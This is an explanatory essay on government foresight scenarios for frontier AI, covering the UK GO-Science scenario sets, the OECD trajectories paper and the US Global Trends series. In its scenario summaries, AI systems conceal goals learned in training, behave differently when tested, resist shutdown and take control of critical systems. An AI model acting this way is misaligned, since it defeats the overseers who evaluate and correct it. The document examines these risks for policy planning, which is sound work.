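# Government foresight scenarios on frontier AI and what they added

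## What are government foresight scenarios on frontier AI?

Foresight in government is the structured study of several possible futures, used to test policy rather than to predict events. It usually produces a set of scenarios, which are written accounts of contrasting, plausible futures, mostly without probabilities. Since 2021, intelligence analysts, ministries and international bodies have written scenarios that deal with artificial intelligence. Several concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The fullest come from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and runs the government's Foresight projects. In 2023 it wrote five scenarios for the year 2030, and in June 2026 it replaced them with five new ones.

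Two scenarios from the 2026 set illustrate the form. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because of a shortage of computing power and good data, a market correction temporarily reduces growth, and many organisations allow AI only limited access and autonomy. In "Take-Off", AI systems outperform human experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029, the United States and China race each other, and the leading system conceals goals that it picked up in training. Both scenarios cover the same six topics, from capability to global cooperation, so an official can test the same policy against each and see where it fails.

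The main documents, by date:

- 2021: The US National Intelligence Council, the American intelligence agencies' body for long-range analysis, published *Global Trends 2040*, in which AI is one force among many.
- October 2023: The UK Government's *Frontier AI* (2023) is a discussion paper on misuse, social harms and loss of control, written for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November.
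- October 2023: *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* draws partly on intelligence assessments, according to the press release, the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023).
- October 2023: The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) is GO-Science's own pre-summit paper and contains short versions of its first five scenarios.
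- April 2025: The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is the full version of that work, dated January 2024 but unpublished for another fifteen months.
- February 2026: Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, set out four paths for AI capability in a working paper for the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies.
- 15 June 2026: The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the rewrite, with new narratives and a new evidence base.

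### Scenarios and forecasts

The writer of a scenario claims only that events could plausibly unfold as described, while a forecaster commits to a number or date that anyone can check later. GO-Science put estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its 2026 work, and Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities.

The case for leaving out probabilities rests on a distinction between risk and deep uncertainty. With risk, people know roughly what could happen, and more data improves their estimates of how likely each outcome is. Under deep uncertainty, they don't know even the range of outcomes, and no amount of calculation can settle it. Officials had some reason to treat AI as deeply uncertain. The experts they consulted for the 2023 UK Government paper gave dates from 2025 to 2070 for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and some answered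 "never". In the same paper, GO-Science made more specific criticisms of quantitative forecasting. Forecasters often draw on a narrow pool of expertise and frequently overestimate or underestimate technological progress. Their models may also leave out what happens when people combine several AI systems, or when law and public opinion slow a product down.

The separation is not strict. In that 2023 paper, GO-Science included the intelligence profession's probability yardstick, on which "almost certain" means 95 to 100%. It then called it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, provided developers could still get data, computing power, money and skills. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated past trends to make their scenarios concrete.

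Choosing which futures to include is also a judgement about likelihood, though nobody labels it as one. In the 2026 GO-Science set, even the lowest capability score represents systems substantially more capable than those available at the time. The OECD set goes lower, with a "Progress Stalls" scenario in which capabilities in 2030 are much the same as in late 2025. Both teams called their range plausible, but without probabilities, readers can't easily tell how seriously they disagree.

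### Risk registers and stories

In a risk register, officials list hazards and rate each for likelihood and impact to decide what to prepare for. In *Future risks of frontier AI*, GO-Science gives a similar list without the ratings. Its eight categories of future risk include new capabilities for malicious actors, poor performance in ordinary use, and irreversible overreliance.

Scenarios show how hazards connect. In Take-Off, an arms race leads the people in charge to dismiss safety concerns. As a result, a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, gains control of critical systems, and staff approve its recommendations though they can barely follow its reasoning. A risk register would probably list rivalry between states, loss of control and overreliance separately, with a different official responsible for each. The drawback of scenarios is that a detailed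 story tends to feel more likely than a bare one, even though a series of events can never be more probable than the least probable event in it.

Researchers and campaigners outside government also write scenarios about AI. The best known is probably *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025 as their best guess. It follows one course of events, almost month by month, to two alternative endings. In a government set, by contrast, the department does not back any single future. GO-Science also made its scenarios "policy-off", meaning it assumed that the UK government takes no new action, because a scenario that already contains a policy is no use for testing one.

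This convention affects how to read the scenarios. GO-Science deliberately left any largely benign future out of its first set, while conceding that a government doing nothing until 2030 is implausible. Those five scenarios are therefore gloomy partly by design, and it would be a mistake to read them as an official view of where AI is heading. In 2026, GO-Science added a more optimistic scenario, "Augmented Growth", for balance.

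Government scenario exercises differ from think tank ones mainly in their position inside government. Officials from thirteen departments and agencies took part in the workshops for the 2026 GO-Science scenarios, and the chief scientific adviser presented the result as a shared baseline for planning across government. Think tanks can use similar methods. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, also has five contrasting scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and recommends using them to stress-test policy.

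### Frontier AI, the safety community and existential risk

In 2023 the UK government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that handle many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as "today's most advanced models". Which models qualify therefore changes as AI improves. In October 2023 the term covered mainly very large neural networks of the type behind GPT-4, which would not qualify now. GO-Science cited measurements by the research organisation METR that show how quickly capabilities have grown. In March 2024 frontier models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, with a success rate near 50%. By February 2026 the task length at that success rate had risen to twelve hours.

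Much of what worries officials involves systems less advanced than those at the frontier. GO-Science used an estimate that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, followed equally capable closed models by about three months. In the 2026 scenarios, only the capability scores refer strictly to the most advanced systems. The passages on misuse, jobs and adoption also cover cheaper and narrower ones.

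"Safety community" here means the researchers and organisations whose main aim is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It includes university centres such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and companies and non-profits such as Conjecture and Apollo Research. Much of its thinking first appears on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The community has no sharp boundary, because AI developers also employ safety researchers, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that helped write the 2026 scenarios, studies many of the same dangers.

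In a note to its 2023 paper, GO-Science defined existential risk as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. Philosophers, following Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, usually mean a risk of anything that would permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. The GO-Science definition therefore includes a collapse from which people recovered after two centuries, which the philosophers would exclude. It is doubtful that it also covers a permanent worldwide tyranny, which the philosophers would count. GO-Science wrote of "existential" harms again in 2026 but left the term out of its glossary.

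### Independent evidence or an echo

If a government's scientists and a group of worried researchers independently name the same dangers, that is a reason to take both groups' findings more seriously. Their agreement adds much less if the researchers had already briefed the government.

The acknowledgements in the 2023 UK Government paper name fifty people, five of whom held positions at the four safety organisations mentioned above. The others include a swarm roboticist, several clinicians, and well-known scholars of technology and ethics such as Jack Stilgoe and Shannon Vallor. A headcount is a poor measure of influence, since one expert may shape a whole passage and another may make only a minor correction. GO-Science's footnotes also cite posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

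The British, OECD and international reports also share contributors and draw on one another's work, so they are not fully independent sources. Hamish Hobbs, the lead drafter of the OECD paper, is in the UK's lists of experts for both 2023 and 2026, by which time he worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks. The second author, Dexter Docherty, is in the 2023 list as well. Hobbs and colleagues thanked Yoshua Bengio and the writing team of the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Bengio chairs. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, a web page that also introduces the scenarios, their paper contributed to the 2026 edition of that review. GO-Science then cited both the review and the OECD paper in its rewrite. Bengio had also reviewed the discussion paper for the 2023 summit,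 as had Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of much safety writing.

Still, officials may have done more than copy where their scenarios overlap with safety research. They had some material that safety researchers generally lack, such as the intelligence assessments behind one of the pre-summit papers, and GO-Science commissioned a small public engagement exercise on its first scenarios. Official papers can also influence the safety literature, as the OECD's contribution to Bengio's review did. Whether officials copied or added something has to be judged separately for each risk.

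### New, neglected or restated

A risk in an official scenario counts as new if no earlier safety text states it, neglected if safety writers had stated it but few had worked on it, and restated if it was already a standard theme. The risk that an AI system resists being switched off is clearly restated, because when GO-Science included it in 2023, it cited two technical papers on the problem from 2016.

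Scenarios should be compared with the research that existed when they were written. The full report of the first scenarios is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025, so a safety paper from autumn 2024 cannot count as its source, even though readers would have seen that paper first. Whether a risk was neglected should be judged against other topics in safety research, by whether it had its own research programmes, experiments and funding, or only a paragraph in a longer list. Compared with investment in AI capabilities, the whole field is neglected. In 2026, GO-Science cited an estimate that this investment may be more than a hundred times investment in alignment research, the effort to make systems act as their operators intend.

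The test has two limits. First, it is hard to prove that a text was the first to state a risk, because safety ideas circulate in forum comments, talks and unpublished drafts long before they reach a paper, and a search may miss them. Second, the result depends heavily on how specifically the risk is described. "People rely too heavily on AI" is a very old worry, whereas "managers stop overriding AI systems because the systems are usually right" might look original. A verdict of "new" is therefore provisional, because a single earlier text would overturn it. "Restated" is much safer, since a few well-known earlier texts are enough to establish it.

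The other limit is that a risk may be new to the safety community but already familiar in another field. In the 2026 scenario "Transformation Economy", displaced workers spend less, and the fall in demand cancels almost all the growth expected from AI. Economists have argued about machines and unemployment since David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles* in 1821. Take-Off includes the danger that automated military decisions leave commanders too little time to catch a mistake, a fear familiar to nuclear strategists during the Cold War. If safety researchers had overlooked either risk, officials would have helped by bringing it to their attention, but the idea would have come from economics or security studies.

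## What had intelligence agencies said about AI risk?

Intelligence analysts could plausibly supply independent evidence about AI, because few of them belong to the safety community and they can read secret material. Their longest public record on the subject is Global Trends, a series of reports in which the US National Intelligence Council looked about two decades ahead. The Council began the series in 1997 and published a new edition roughly every four years, so that each incoming administration had one when drafting its national security strategy.

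The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* series drew little on secret intelligence. In the preface to *Global Trends* (2017), Gregory Treverton, then the Council's chairman, wrote that secrets are not much help in looking beyond a year or two. His staff instead sought ideas from more than 2,500 people in over 35 countries. The Council's *GT 2040 Acknowledgements*, for the 2021 edition, credits fourteen outside bodies with research, including RAND, Brookings and Oxford Economics. Most are foreign policy institutes or forecasting firms, and none works mainly on preventing AI catastrophe. The Council therefore probably formed its views on AI without much input from safety researchers, although both groups could read the same published literature.

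### The 2012 and 2017 editions

The fifth edition, *Global Trends 2030: Alternative Worlds*, came out in December 2012 and said little about AI. It discussed automation, robotics and the analysis of very large datasets, mainly for their effects on jobs, manufacturing and surveillance. It also listed eight "black swans", events that would cause the greatest disruption if they happened. These included a severe pandemic and a solar storm, but none involved AI. The omission is understandable, since the image-recognition result that set off the current wave of AI was only a few months old. But Nick Bostrom had included badly designed superintelligence in a published list of extinction risks ten years earlier.

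In the next edition, published in 2017, the National Intelligence Council treated AI as a labour market problem. It warned that automation and AI might change industries faster than economies could adjust, and that white-collar work was exposed as well as factory work. It followed the effects further than many writers did at the time. If machines replaced workers and held down wages, income tax revenue would grow more slowly than the economy or even shrink, and governments might have to rely more on taxes such as VAT. Poor countries might lose their usual route to development, because low-value manufacturing would need fewer unskilled workers. The Council also expected AI-based prediction in finance to affect the stability of the financial system.

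The same edition contains one sentence on catastrophe. After discussing technologies that might change what it means to be human, the Council wrote that existential risks from some applications "are real, especially in synthetic biology, genome editing, and AI". It didn't explain there what an AI system might do or how anyone might prevent it. The edition's three scenarios centre on slow growth and a retreat from globalisation ("Islands"), rivalry between major powers ("Orbits"), and the rise of local governments and private groups ("Communities"). "Orbits" includes the use of a nuclear weapon, but none of the three includes a disaster caused by AI.

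### Global Trends 2040

The seventh edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, came out in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT. It first projects "structural forces" in demographics, the environment, economics and technology, then examines how people and governments might respond, and finally presents five scenarios. Three questions shaped the scenarios: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states choose to prioritise. The pace of AI progress was not one of these questions, and AI has an explicit role in only two of the five scenarios.

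| Scenario | The world in 2040 | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | The United States and its allies lead a democratic revival, while repression stifles innovation in China and Russia | Shared research on AI, biotechnology and other fields leads to an economic boom; democracies lead in AI by the mid-2030s and set standards to limit harms from technology |
| A World Adrift | Major powers ignore international rules, rich democracies stagnate, and China dominates its region | None named; technology in general provides no solutions |
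| Competitive Coexistence | The United States and China trade heavily while they compete for influence and technological leadership | None named; the Chinese bloc relies on surveillance technology |
| Separate Silos | Globalisation collapses into largely self-sufficient blocs | AI, new energy technology and 3D printing help to keep some blocs economically viable |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | The European Union and China lead sweeping reforms after a global famine | None named |

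In both scenarios that mention AI, it is an economic asset for whoever has it. No AI system causes an accident or escapes human control in any of the five scenarios, and the only "existential threat" in them is the famine. This follows fairly directly from the three questions, which are about states and their choices, so AI could only enter as something states use. An official who wanted to test an AI policy would therefore have found little in these scenarios to test it against.

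There is much more about AI in the technology chapter, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the Council's parent body, also put online as ODNI's *Structural Forces*. The authors distinguished narrow AI, which solves specific problems, from artificial general intelligence, and then kept almost entirely to the narrow kind. Their main concerns were:

- **Work:** AI transforms nearly every industry and creates some jobs while it eliminates others, with large shifts in who gains.
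- **Surveillance:** Authoritarian governments use growing stores of data to monitor and even control their populations.
- **Opacity:** People cannot see how a system reaches its decisions, which makes bias, unexpected outcomes and deliberate misdirection more likely.
- **Tampering:** Attackers feed false data to AI applications in order to skew their output.
- **War:** Wide adoption of AI by armed forces raises the risk of misuse, of unintended engagements and of escalation.

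The chapter also covers the competitive pressures that would later dominate official scenarios. Political and business leaders were "pouring resources" into AI in the hope of being first. Countries that fell behind, especially poorer ones, might have to commit to technologies before anyone fully understood the implications. The National Intelligence Council saw the danger of such haste mainly as wasted investment and technological dead ends, whereas safety researchers had warned for some years that the same pressure would lead the top developers to cut corners on safety. In a box on terrorism elsewhere in the report, the council wrote that AI-guided vehicles could let a single terrorist strike dozens of targets in one incident.

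### The "runaway AI" passage

The technology chapter of the ODNI text ends with a paragraph on existential risks, which includes the sentence "Anthropomorphic risks include runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons, or nuclear war." "Anthropomorphic", which means human-like, is presumably a mistake for "anthropogenic", which means caused by people.

Global Trends 2040 described existential threats as ones that could damage life on a global scale, a loose standard that COVID-19 might have met. It called these events improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and recommended working out in advance how to reduce the risks, to provide some resilience to outside shocks. It did not explain what "runaway" AI means, who might build such a system, or when.

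All four dangers had been on Bostrom's 2002 list, which included nuclear war, engineered pathogens, the misuse of nanotechnology and a superintelligence with mistaken goals. In Bostrom's example of the last, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, published a year before *Global Trends 2040*, put the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten from unaligned AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. These estimates are personal judgements, and many people think the figure for AI is far too high, but they rank the dangers, which the Council did not do. The Council described all four as low-probability events, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's estimate for AI.

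By the test set out earlier, the passage restates a standard theme of safety writing in less detail than the originals, and it may have lost their emphasis on prevention. Resilience makes sense for a shock that comes from outside and leaves survivors, such as a volcanic eruption or most pandemics. A runaway AI system would come from an identifiable company or government laboratory, and on Bostrom's account nobody would be left to recover. Safety researchers therefore put most of their effort into prevention. The Council's general phrase about strategies to reduce risk could include prevention but gives no direction on it.

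The paragraph shows that by 2021 the idea was respectable enough for a US intelligence body to print. The Council had already called existential risk from AI "real" four years earlier.

### The UK's assessment to 2025

By contrast, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, released in October 2023 alongside GO-Science's first paper on frontier AI, looks only eighteen months ahead. That short horizon suits a paper based partly on intelligence assessments, given Treverton's remark about how far ahead secrets are useful. The paper covers generative AI (systems that produce new content such as text, images or video) but excludes military uses.

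Much of the assessment focused on people who might use AI to do harm. It judged that criminals would adopt the technology about as quickly as everyone else and use it for fraud, impersonation, ransomware and child sexual abuse images, but would have less success in creating new kinds of malware. Terrorists might gain help with propaganda, recruitment and planning, but they would still need materials and equipment for a sophisticated physical attack, and the assessment judged this almost certain to remain an obstacle. It was more guarded about chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It said that AI could assemble the relevant knowledge, and that practical barriers such as hands-on skill and access to components were already falling.

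*Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* sorted the risks into three overlapping domains. Digital risks, such as cyber-attacks and scams, ranked highest for both likelihood and impact. Risks to politics and society, chiefly manipulation and loss of trust in information, would grow until they were as significant as the digital ones. Physical risks would probably rise as organisations built AI into infrastructure. In all three domains, the paper forecast that the technology would amplify existing dangers more than create new ones.

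Unlike the Council, the British authors tied their words to numbers, using the same probability yardstick as GO-Science.

| Judgement for the period to 2025 | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI makes previously unattainable attacks possible for less skilled attackers | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Threats emerge that nobody has anticipated | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Criminals adopt generative AI as fast as the general population | Highly likely | 80–90% |
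| Generative AI speeds up related technologies, such as quantum computing and biotechnology | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| The pace of AI development slows | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |

Someone could check most of these claims in 2026, at least roughly. The second is an exception, because some unanticipated threat will nearly always turn up.

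The assessment does not cover loss of control. It mentions accidents, unpredictable systems and "compromised human decision-making", but not a system that pursues goals of its own. It defines a threat as a malicious risk involving an actor with intent, which left little room for such a system, and few people in 2023 expected AI systems to escape human control within eighteen months. The government covered loss of control separately in its main discussion paper that month, so it had not overlooked the risk, but someone who read only the security assessment would not have known that.

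Most of the risks in the officials' assessment were already familiar to safety researchers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, from universities, OpenAI and several non-profits, also sorted the dangers into digital, physical and political security and argued that AI would expand existing threats. The three categories are fairly natural, so the resemblance doesn't prove borrowing, but it is enough to class these risks as "restated". The officials added a deadline, a ranking and a set of probabilities, which the 2018 paper had not given. They also counted public anxiety as a risk in its own right, reasoning that exaggerated fears could keep people from adopting a useful technology. Safety researchers have had less reason to dwell on this risk.

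The 2024 edition of the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* covers much of what the assessment leaves out. It looks as far ahead as 2055 and considers technology alongside demographic pressure, climate change and competition between major powers. It is meant to inform long-term defence planning, so military AI is central to its remit. A police force deciding how to deal with voice-cloning fraud needs the assessment's eighteen-month view, but that view is of little use to a ministry ordering ships that will serve for thirty years. GO-Science largely covered the years in between, when frontier AI might change most.

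### Are trend reports too vague to test?

A natural objection to Global Trends is that almost nothing could prove it wrong, and much of its technology chapter supports this. Global Trends said, for instance, that by 2040 AI would benefit "almost every aspect of life", and that perspectives on its ethics would probably differ around the world. Short of catastrophe, it is hard to imagine a future in which either statement is false.

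The Council has consistently replied that it never meant to predict the future. In 2012 it said it aimed to provide "a framework for thinking about the future", as quoted in *Alternative Worlds*, the Claremont Review of Books' review of that edition. In 2017 it dropped the year from the title because a date conveyed "a false precision". In the 2021 foreword, the Council described the scenarios as a way to widen readers' sense of what is possible, and promised that the authors had shown their evidence and considered how they could be wrong.

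This defends the scenarios well but the technology chapter less well. In the same foreword, the National Intelligence Council wrote that it had chosen its four structural forces, technology included, partly because it could project them with reasonable confidence. That amounts to a forecast, which should be checked like any other. The Council handled this properly in the regional annex, where it claimed moderate confidence in its figures for population and median age, and less in those for economic output and digital readiness, which depend more on human choices. It gave no such ratings in the passages on AI.

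Some of the technology claims are specific enough to check. The Council repeated an estimate that the Internet of Things, everyday devices connected to networks, would grow from 10 billion devices in 2018 to 64 billion by 2025. Later industry counts came to only about 20 billion, although the total depends heavily on how "device" is defined.

Before the 2012 edition, the Council also commissioned an academic review of the four earlier ones and published the main findings. The reviewers thought the Council had generally foreseen the direction of change but underestimated its speed, most obviously in the case of China's rise. They also wanted more on crises and sudden breaks, since the word "trends" suggests continuity. Both criticisms apply to the later treatment of AI. The Council expected AI's benefits by 2040 to include personalised education and better everyday software, and early versions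 of both were in wide use within three years of publication. The forecast was not wrong, because "by 2040" includes 2024, but such a wide window hides the kind of error about speed that the reviewers had found.

Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, wrote in a column for *The National Interest*, also posted on QOSHE as *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, that past editions of the series had identified global pandemics and rising migration in advance. They had, and the Council deserves credit for that. But this is limited evidence of skill, because each edition names dozens of possibilities and a fair score would include the ones that never happened. The warning about runaway AI cannot yet be counted as a success or a failure, because the Council gave neither a date nor a mechanism to look for.

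### The end of the series

The Council's Strategic Futures Group, which produced Global Trends, drafted an eighth edition for 2025, but it never came out. That edition would have shown whether the Council changed its mind about AI after ChatGPT. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0, which eliminated the group and ended work on the report. In its *Fact Sheet* on the changes, ODNI accused the group of pushing "a partisan political agenda". It said Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and found that it violated professional standards of analysis and ran counter to all of the president's national security priorities.

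These are separate complaints, and only the first concerns the quality of the work. A long-range report that never conflicted with a president's priorities would be of little use to the president. Outsiders cannot judge the charge of faulty analysis because ODNI gave no examples and the draft is unpublished. A week after the announcement, ODNI's *ICYMI* (2025) circulated praise for the reorganisation as a whole, including from an unnamed Senate source who told Breitbart that Gabbard had "knocked it out of the park".

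Former officials gave the *New York Times* another explanation, saying that the report's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that Global Trends had ever had a political agenda and called the attack on its authors "offensive and wrong". He also warned that the country might be less prepared for threats such as climate change. The dispute doesn't seem to have involved AI, so the loss of the Council's long-range work on AI was probably a side effect.

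In the same reorganisation, ODNI also scaled back its centre for counterproliferation and biosecurity, whose work related to two of the dangers the Council had listed alongside runaway AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. ODNI called the centre redundant because Council staff already followed weapons of mass destruction, and it moved the centre's core functions into the Council and another part of the office. It also told IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, to invest in solutions to near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might never become relevant.

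Most of what remains in 2026 is short-range. The National Intelligence Council still exists, but without its futures team. The intelligence agencies still publish an Annual Threat Assessment, which concentrates on current and near-term dangers. Its scope has also narrowed, as The Standing reported in *Gabbard's 2026 threat assessment drops climate and foreign election-interference analysis* (2026). Outside the intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models for national security risks, but it measures systems that already exist. Global Trends appears to have no public successor.

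Reviving the *Global Trends* series would be slow. Straight Arrow News reported that each edition took months of work under the outgoing administration so that the incoming one could publish it soon after taking office. The 2021 edition appeared about two months after Joe Biden's inauguration, and the 2017 edition came out on 9 January, eleven days before Donald Trump's inauguration (ODNI, *NIC Releases Global Trends*, 2017). Unless the present administration rebuilds the team, a president who takes office in January 2029 and wants a new edition will have to start without staff or a draft.

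## How did the Government Office for Science build its scenarios?

The Government Office for Science started its 2023 scenarios from questions mainly about AI, whereas the National Intelligence Council had started from questions about states. Four of the office's five questions concern the technology, its owners and its users, and the fifth concerns relations between countries. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed through workshops and peer review. The office worked quickly because the scenarios had to inform the Bletchley Park summit, and it warned that it might have missed some evidence and perspectives as a result.

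### From 27 uncertainties to five stories

GO-Science first listed 27 factors that seemed important to the future of AI and hard to predict. They ranged from whether models could improve themselves to whether countries would bring chip production home. Officials grouped the factors into five "critical uncertainties" and described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030.

| Uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
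|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement; systems answer requests under human oversight | An early AGI that sets its own goals, improves itself and acts in the physical world |
| Access | Large technology firms own the models and control who uses them | Start-ups and open-source developers compete, and more people run models locally |
| Safety | Safety work falls behind, and AI runs some critical systems anyway | Safety work keeps pace, and models reflect widely accepted values |
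| Use | Few attractive products, little public consultation, negative public feeling | AI is part of many daily routines, with public consultation and positive public feeling |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and their rules diverge | Countries share resources and align their rules |

GO-Science conceded that these either-or choices were unrealistic, but it needed them to keep the number of combinations manageable. Two outcomes on each of five axes give 32 combinations. The five-point scale that officials later used for scoring would have given 3,125.

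The Government Office for Science used morphological analysis to narrow down the 32 combinations. As *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes, analysts take two outcomes at a time, from different axes, and ask whether both could hold in the same world, rather than judging whole futures. Five axes with two outcomes each yield 40 such pairs. Ruling out one pair removes every combination that contains it, which is eight of the 32 because the other three axes can still vary.

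High capability fits with controlled access. The experts expected the most capable models to still need huge amounts of data and computing power, which only large firms could afford, and those firms could then decide who used the models. Open access fits poorly with high global cooperation, which the experts thought would be difficult where access was uncontrolled. Once anyone can copy and adapt a powerful model, governments can do much less to control it through an agreement.

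The second judgement is about likelihood rather than logic, since countries could still work together to police the misuse of open models. Ritchey distinguishes contradictions in terms from pairs that people consider highly improbable in practice, and openness and cooperation are an improbable pair. Much of the filtering therefore consisted of forecasts about whether particular pairs were likely, without numerical probabilities. GO-Science published the pairings its experts found most coherent, but its account of the method does not list the ones it ruled out.

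The check removed 19 combinations and left 13. This was a fairly small reduction, as Ritchey puts the typical figure at 90% or even 99%, though usually from a much larger starting number. The experts then voted, and GO-Science kept five scenarios that they considered diverse and interesting enough. It gave neither the shortlist nor the vote counts, so outsiders can't tell which eight combinations were rejected or how close the vote was.

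In the last stage, officials wrote the narratives and put back the detail that the either-or choices had removed. Each narrative has turning points in 2025 to show how the world might get from the present to 2030. In one, a conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips, which pushes open-source developers towards systems that need less computing power. Each narrative also has estimates of how widely different groups use AI, which officials derived from the narrative and not from a quantitative study.

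### The five scenarios of 2023

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** In the late 2020s open-source developers combine narrower systems into highly capable autonomous agents, and the big companies need weeks to catch up. Academics use the agents to make rapid discoveries, but cyber-attacks multiply, and by 2030 intelligence services know of terrorist groups developing bioweapons.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** Large technology firms sell narrow but very capable systems that automate work in areas such as IT, accounting and transport. The systems do what their operators expect, yet unemployment and poverty rise and a public backlash follows.
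- **AI "Wild West":** Start-ups, large companies, open-source developers and authoritarian states all supply moderately capable systems, and new digital businesses flourish. Fraud, impersonation and espionage grow faster than the authorities can handle.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge:** After years in which AI has raised living standards, a large company launches a system that appears to be AGI. It has passed the agreed safety checks, but evaluators worry that it recognises when they are testing it and behaves accordingly.
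- **AI Disappoints:** Persistent errors and a shortage of good data slow progress, and investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing. Some people benefit from AI and others fall victim to its misuse, but most are indifferent.

The Government Office for Science scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high). On access, 5 means the leading systems are open to almost anyone. The table lists the scenarios from the least capable AI to the most.

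| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the five scenarios have at least one score of 3, which corresponds to neither extreme. Readers therefore cannot work out from the table which combination each scenario started from.

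### The 2026 rewrite

In 2026 the Government Office for Science kept the framework but adjusted it after peer review. The biggest change was to make labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, because the old "use" axis had mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. The upper extreme of that axis also combined widespread use with public consultation and positive feeling, so a country that depended on AI but resented it had no obvious place at either end. The 2026 scenario "Transformation Economy" combines an adoption score of 5 with large protests against AI.

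GO-Science also moved constraints such as computing power and data from the access axis to capability, and renamed several uncertainties. For example, "Level and distribution of use" became "Adoption", and "Safety" became "Security". It described the new names as clearer, but it also changed what the safety axis covered. In 2023 that axis included bias, while misuse came under "use". The 2026 version covers alignment, control, interpretability (how well people can understand a model's inner workings) and malicious use, and no longer has a heading for bias. A 4 for safety in the first set therefore measures something somewhat different from a 4 for security in the second.

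The ends of the scales also reflect what seemed plausible in 2026. A 5 for cooperation describes a world in which countries still compete and build AI weapons but agree on shared standards for governing AI, and a 5 for security still allows for some malicious use.

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
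| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the narrative headings, and other parts of the document differ from them in places. According to Annex C, which compares the old and new sets, access in Slow Burn went from 1 to 2, not 3. The written descriptions of the charts put security in Slow Burn at about 5 and cooperation in Augmented Growth at about 4. The differences are small but could affect calculations that use the scores.

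Augmented Growth is a new, optimistic scenario. In it, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work, and the economy booms. The other four scenarios are based on the first set. Slow Burn replaces AI Disappoints, Open Frontier replaces the "Wild West", and Transformation Economy replaces AI Disrupts the Workforce. Take-Off merges Knife's Edge with Unpredictable Advanced AI.

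Six axes would give 64 combinations, but GO-Science described no new round of filtering or voting. It revised the stories and then changed their scores to match. For example, it scored capability in Open Frontier at 1, down from 3 in the scenario's predecessor, to show a slowdown. The extremes of the axes helped to generate the scenarios in 2023, but by 2026 the scores seem mainly to describe stories officials had already chosen.

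One advantage of the new set for testing policy is that officials can compare scenarios with the same level of AI capability and see how much depends on other factors. Slow Burn and Open Frontier share a level, but defenders mostly contain malicious use in the first and struggle with it in the second. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a level, but unemployment is stable in the first and reaches recession levels in the second.

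### What can the method find?

Working through a grid makes people consider combinations they might not have chosen. In 2023 the experts associated high capability with controlled access and low capability with open access. Two of the final scenarios reverse these pairings. Unpredictable Advanced AI scores highest on both capability and access, and AI Disappoints scores lowest on both.

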